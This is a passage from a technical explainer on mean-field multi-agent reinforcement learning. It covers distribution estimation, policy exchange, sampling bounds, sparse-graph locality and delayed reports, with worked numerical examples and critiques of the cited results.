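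The last step can produce a large error. Suppose 500 agents are on a grid of 400 cells, and one agent has counts for 100 cells that contain 200 agents. It assumes that the other 300 cells hold one agent each. If the remaining 300 agents are all in a single cell, the estimate misplaces about 60 per cent of the team.

With enough rounds of communication, the estimate becomes exact, provided that the network is connected and does not change during the exchange, and that each agent can at least see its own cell. The number of rounds needed for every count to reach every agent equals the network's diameter, which is the largest number of links on a shortest path between any two agents. If agents can broadcast over one fifth of the grid's diagonal, a message needs at least five rounds to cross from corner to corner.

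During training, agents estimate the team's average reward in a similar way. Each agent attaches an ID to its reward so that no agent counts it twice.

### Copying better policies

Benjamin and Abate's agents also exchange policies. Each agent trains its own neural network on its own experience, then tries out the resulting policy for 20 steps and adds up its own discounted rewards. It broadcasts this score and the network's roughly 180,000 parameters. Each agent then keeps its own policy or adopts one it has received, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ). A policy that scores half a point more than another is about 150 times as likely to be chosen when τ = 0.1, but only 1.6 times as likely when τ = 1. Scores from 20 steps are noisy, and a higher τ makes it less likely that a policy spreads through the team because of one lucky score.

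The score has to be individual, because the team's average reward would be the same for every policy being tried at the same time. But a policy can score well by making other agents worse off. In the earlier example of the wide and narrow roads, commuters on the narrow road take 30 minutes when traffic is split evenly, but if the rest copy them, everyone takes an hour.

Benjamin and Abate prove that one iteration of training with policy exchange improves the team's return more, in expectation, than one iteration of central or independent learning. They assume the scores rank the policies correctly. For the comparison with central learning, they also assume that the estimates of the distribution and the average reward are exact, and that all agents end up with the same policy. For the comparison with independent learning in tasks that reward agents for behaving differently, they assume that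 the gain from copying a better policy outweighs the loss of diversity, which excludes cases like the commuters. These theorems compare policy exchange with other ways of learning, not with the best possible policy, and they do not prove that training converges.

Their central learner is also a weak baseline. It gives every agent the update of one arbitrary agent, so that update is of average quality. If the quality of 500 updates were normally distributed, the best would be about three standard deviations above the average. A central learner that tested all 500 and distributed the best one would have the same advantage as the network.

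In the experiments, 500 agents on a 20 × 20 grid learned six tasks, two that rewarded gathering and four that rewarded spreading out, with one round of messages at a time and five random seeds. Networked agents, which exchanged policies, did much better than independent learners on all six tasks, whatever their broadcast range. The independent learners hardly improved. The networked agents also beat the central learner on the four spreading tasks. On the gathering tasks, the central learner did better than networked agents with ranges of up to 60 per cent of the diagonal. With ten rounds of messages, the networked agents beat it on one of these two tasks at every range. Results changed little when 90 per cent of the links failed.

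On the spreading tasks, agents with shorter ranges generally did better. Good policies did not travel as far in one round, so the team's policies stayed more varied.

These experiments test the exchange of policies during training much more than the estimation of the distribution. The networked agents performed about as well when Benjamin and Abate replaced every agent's estimate with zeros, and giving agents the true distribution did not help. In all six tasks, the population can settle into a fixed distribution and agents do not affect one another's movements, so knowing the current distribution does little to improve a policy. Benjamin and Abate call for tests on tasks where policies need that information.

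### Asking a sample of the team

Agents can take a random sample instead of a full count, and the sample's accuracy hardly depends on the size of the team. If a share p of a large team is in some state, the share in a sample of k agents has a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/k). For k = 100, this is at most 5 percentage points, whether the team has a thousand agents or a million.

In a stable population with a correct model, sampling is less accurate than computing the distribution. With 10,000 agents, the actual share typically differs from the computed one by about half a percentage point, compared with about five points for an estimate from a sample of 100. But a sample contains information about events that the model cannot predict. In the hidden-coin example, a sample of 101 agents is enough to identify the right side about 98 per cent of the time.

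Agents that draw separate samples hold different estimates, which can be a problem when they need to act together. Suppose a team should gather at either of two sites, and 52 per cent of its agents are at site A. If each agent goes to the site that holds the majority of its own sample of 100, only about 66 per cent go to A. Nearly every new sample then shows a majority at A, so the team gathers there in the second step. If all the agents had received the same sample, they would have gathered in the first step.

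In other tasks, separate samples are better. One example is the two-state population from the discussion of stability, in which any imbalance grows by half at each step, with 10,000 agents that can each shift their own chances by up to 0.4. If each agent corrects the imbalance it sees in its own sample of 100, the mistakes cancel out across the team, and the standard deviation of the share in each state stays near half a percentage point. If all agents use the same sample, they make the same mistake, and the standard deviation is about 7.5 points.

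### A guarantee for sampled policies

Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove how much a team loses by using samples. Their model has one global agent, such as a dispatcher, and n local agents, such as drivers. A local agent's next state depends on its own state and action and on the global agent's state. The team's reward is the global agent's reward plus the average reward of the local agents. Local agents therefore affect one another only through the global agent's decisions, a much weaker link than in the taxi fleet, where drivers directly reduce one another's chances.

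The training algorithm finds a policy for a small system with the global agent and only k of the n local agents. The table of values it has to learn then grows as k^Z instead of n^Z, where Z is the number of combinations of local state and action. With Z = 4, sampling ten of a thousand agents reduces this factor from 10¹² to 10⁴.

When the full team runs the policy, the global agent draws k local agents at random at each step and acts as if they were the whole team. Each local agent draws k − 1 others and does the same. With high probability over the training data, the loss relative to the best policy that sees every agent's state is at most of order 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors. This bound covers both the loss from missing information and the loss from training on a small system.

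The constant is large, as in other bounds of this kind. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.9, and there are ten local states, two local actions and two global actions. For a sample of 100 from 10,000 agents, the theorem guarantees a loss of at most about 34.5, which is uninformative because no two policies in this problem can differ in value by more than 20. In Anand and colleagues' experiments, the learned policies improved steadily as k increased, and training was much faster than with mean field Q-learning on the full team.

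Sampling reduces the computation needed for learning but does not necessarily reduce communication. If each of 10,000 local agents asks 99 others for their states, the team exchanges about a million reports per step, whereas a central count would need 10,000 reports and a broadcast. The advantage of sampling is that no single agent has to process the whole team's reports. The samples must be random, because a taxi driver who asks only nearby taxis learns about the district rather than the whole fleet.

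### When the team settles for an equilibrium

*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) removes the need for local agents to query one another. The global agent still sees k local states at each step, but a local agent sees only its own state and the global agent's. The training algorithm alternates between improving the global agent's policy and improving the local policy, holding the other fixed each time. It accepts a new policy only if the estimated value rises by more than a tolerance of order 1/√k, and stops when a proposed change makes too little difference.

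The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium. Changing only the global agent's policy, or only a local agent's, would raise the team's reward by at most order 1/√k, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee is weaker than the one for agents that all draw samples, because the team might still do much better by changing both policies together.

For example, suppose a dispatcher chooses which of two depots will be open at the next step, while each driver chooses which depot to go to. If depot A is open, a driver earns 3 there and 2 at B. If depot B is open, a driver earns 4 there and nothing at A. The team does best if B is open and everyone goes there.

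The algorithm starts with policies that choose at random, so half the drivers are at each depot. Opening A then earns 2.5 per driver on average, and opening B earns 2. The dispatcher learns to open A, the drivers learn to go to A, and the team earns 3 per step instead of 4. Neither side can improve alone. If only the dispatcher switched to B, the drivers would earn nothing, and if only one driver switched to B, that driver would earn 2. Sampling more drivers does not help, because the dispatcher already knows where they all are.

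Anand and Karmarkar accept this limitation because agents with so little information cannot run the fully informed policy. In their model, however, agents could also compute the distribution. Every local agent sees the global agent's state, which is all that connects the local agents. If they know the initial distribution and the transition rule, they can update the distribution from the global agent's successive states. For 10,000 local agents, this would usually be more accurate than a sample of 100. Sampling is more useful when the model is poor or the initial distribution is unknown.

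### When agents have different neighbours

So far, every agent has been trying to estimate the same distribution. But in a network of traffic lights, congestion at one junction depends mostly on the junctions next to it. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, describe such teams with weights W(i, j) that measure how strongly agent j affects agent i. Agent i responds to its own weighted distribution of the other agents' states and actions. The weights sum to 1 over all the agents that affect a given agent, and also over all the agents it affects.

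If an agent's reward is a weighted sum of the shares it sees, plus a term for its own state and action, then differences in what agents see cancel out in the team's average reward. This happens because every agent exerts the same total influence, so the weighted distributions average to the ordinary population distribution. Mondal and colleagues conclude from this that ordinary mean field control, which ignores the weights, predicts the team's value with an error of order 1/√N.

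This theorem is too broad as stated, because it allows transitions to depend nonlinearly on neighbours' states, in which case the variation between neighbourhoods may not cancel out. Suppose each agent has five neighbours with equal weight, and its next state is 1 with probability equal to the square of the share of its neighbours in state 1. Half the agents start in state 1, scattered at random. Mean field control predicts that 25 per cent will be in state 1 at the next step. But the share among five neighbours varies from agent to agent, and the average of its square is 0.25 + 0.25/5, so 30 per cent of a large team ends up in state 1. This gap of 5 percentage points remains as the team grows and shrinks only if each agent has more neighbours.

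In the experiments, each of N firms affected five others. The difference between the policy's value in the finite team and its value in the infinite population fell as N grew, even when rewards were slightly nonlinear. The experiments did not compare the policy with the best policy for the finite team.

The policies in this theorem take the agent's own weighted distribution as an input, so agents still have to observe their neighbours. Mondal and colleagues did not extend their result on local policies to such teams, where the mean field is "hard to define". Computing the distribution instead of observing it is also difficult in practice, because an agent can compute the average neighbourhood accurately and still know little about its own. For example, if half the team is in state 1 at random, the share among an agent's five neighbours has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, however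 large the team is.

### How far an agent needs to look

In *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs*, Schmidt and Cui (2026) therefore replace the distribution of states with a distribution of neighbourhoods, which records how often each pattern of links and states occurs around an agent. For a large network in which each agent has few neighbours, this distribution follows a deterministic path, as the distribution of states does in ordinary mean field control. They prove that the best policy for the infinite-network limit is near-optimal among shared policies of this kind when the network is large enough, but they give no rate of convergence.

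They also state that with T − t steps left, the best policy needs only the states of agents within T − t links. Effects travel one link per step, so more distant agents cannot influence an agent's own rewards before the end.

But an agent that maximizes the whole team's reward may need to know the states of agents further away. Suppose four agents stand in a line and two steps remain. At the last step, agent 2 earns a reward if agents 1 and 3 are in different states. Agent 3 is about to copy agent 4's current state, while agent 1 can choose its next state freely. Agent 1's best choice therefore depends on the current state of agent 4, three links away.

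Even the smaller radius soon covers many agents. On a street grid, 61 junctions lie within five links of a given junction, including itself, and 221 lie within ten. A short radius is enough for a long run only if the influence of distant agents fades.

Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, in *Local Policies for Graph-Structured Markov Decision Processes*, study networks where each agent's next state depends on the states and actions of its immediate neighbours. Each agent chooses its action using the states of all agents within m links. They prove that, under a stability condition, some set of these local policies performs nearly as well as the best policy that uses the state of the whole network, and that the loss shrinks exponentially as m increases. This shows that such policies exist, but agents still have to find them.

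The condition is a type named after the mathematician Roland Dobrushin. It uses a matrix that measures how much each agent's next state depends on each other agent's current state. If every row of the matrix sums to at most ρ, a change in one agent's state has an effect at most of order ρᵐ when it first reaches an agent m links away. Over ten links, the effect falls to about 3 per cent if ρ = 0.7, but about 60 per cent of it may remain if ρ = 0.95.

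Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* that looking only at a small neighbourhood works when distant agents have little effect on an agent's long-run value. They argue that the usual tests for this are often too strict because they consider the worst possible actions. A team may fail such a test even though its actual policy keeps influences local.

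These results do not help when all agents affect each other equally, because each agent's neighbourhood is then the entire team. Mean field control works there because each agent has only about 1/N of the influence and the population average is predictable. In a sparse network, the average over an agent's neighbours is unpredictable, but the agent has only a few neighbours to watch. Teams in between may be the hardest, because with 50 neighbours the standard deviation of the share in a given state can still be 7 percentage points, and watching all 50 may be difficult.

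### Reports that arrive late

Messages take time, so a report of the distribution may be out of date when it arrives, and an agent in a fast-changing population may do better to ignore it. If 90 per cent of the taxi fleet starts in busy zones and every taxi stays put, the share in busy zones is about 17 per cent one step later. A driver who relies on a report from the previous step is therefore wrong by 73 percentage points, but could have computed the current share almost exactly from the correct starting share.

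Old reports can mislead agents even after the fleet has settled. Suppose a fraction a of any random deviation from the computed share survives each step, and the deviations have variance σ². The computed share then has an error variance of σ². A report that is d steps old has an error variance of

2σ²(1 − aᵈ),

because the share has both lost part of its old deviation and picked up a new one. The report is more accurate than the computed share only if aᵈ is greater than 1/2. For the taxis, a is about 0.15, so a report that is one step old is already worse. With 100 taxis, its typical error is 5.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the computed share. If a were 0.9, reports would be more accurate for up to six steps.

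An agent with a correct model can do better by starting from the old report and computing forward. The error variance is then σ²(1 − a²ᵈ), which is never more than σ². For the taxis the improvement is negligible, because little of an old deviation remains.

Late reports can be essential in an unstable population. Where imbalances grow by half at each step, a share computed without reports eventually becomes useless. If 10,000 agents receive reports that are one step old, use them to predict the current imbalance and correct for it, the standard deviation of the share is about 0.9 percentage points. With reports three steps old, it is about 2.2 points, which is still far better than letting the whole team drift into one state.

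However, agents must account for the delay. If they treat a one-step-old report as current and try to cancel the whole imbalance, they keep correcting errors they have already corrected. The team then swings from one side to the other, and the swings grow by about 22 per cent per step. The swings die out if the agents correct only half as strongly.

The effect of delay likewise depends on how often a shared shock changes. If a hidden coin is tossed only once, agents can infer the result from an old report of the distribution as well as from a new one, but if the coin is tossed again at every step, a report from the previous step does not help them infer the current result.

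When agents relay messages over a network, the information each agent receives varies in age. If a message crosses one link per step, an agent knows where its neighbours were one step ago and where agents five links away were five steps ago. Benjamin and Abate avoid this problem by assuming that all rounds of messages finish before the next action. Without that assumption, agents would have to timestamp every count and project each one forward to the current step separately, and agents in different parts of the network would still arrive at different estimates.
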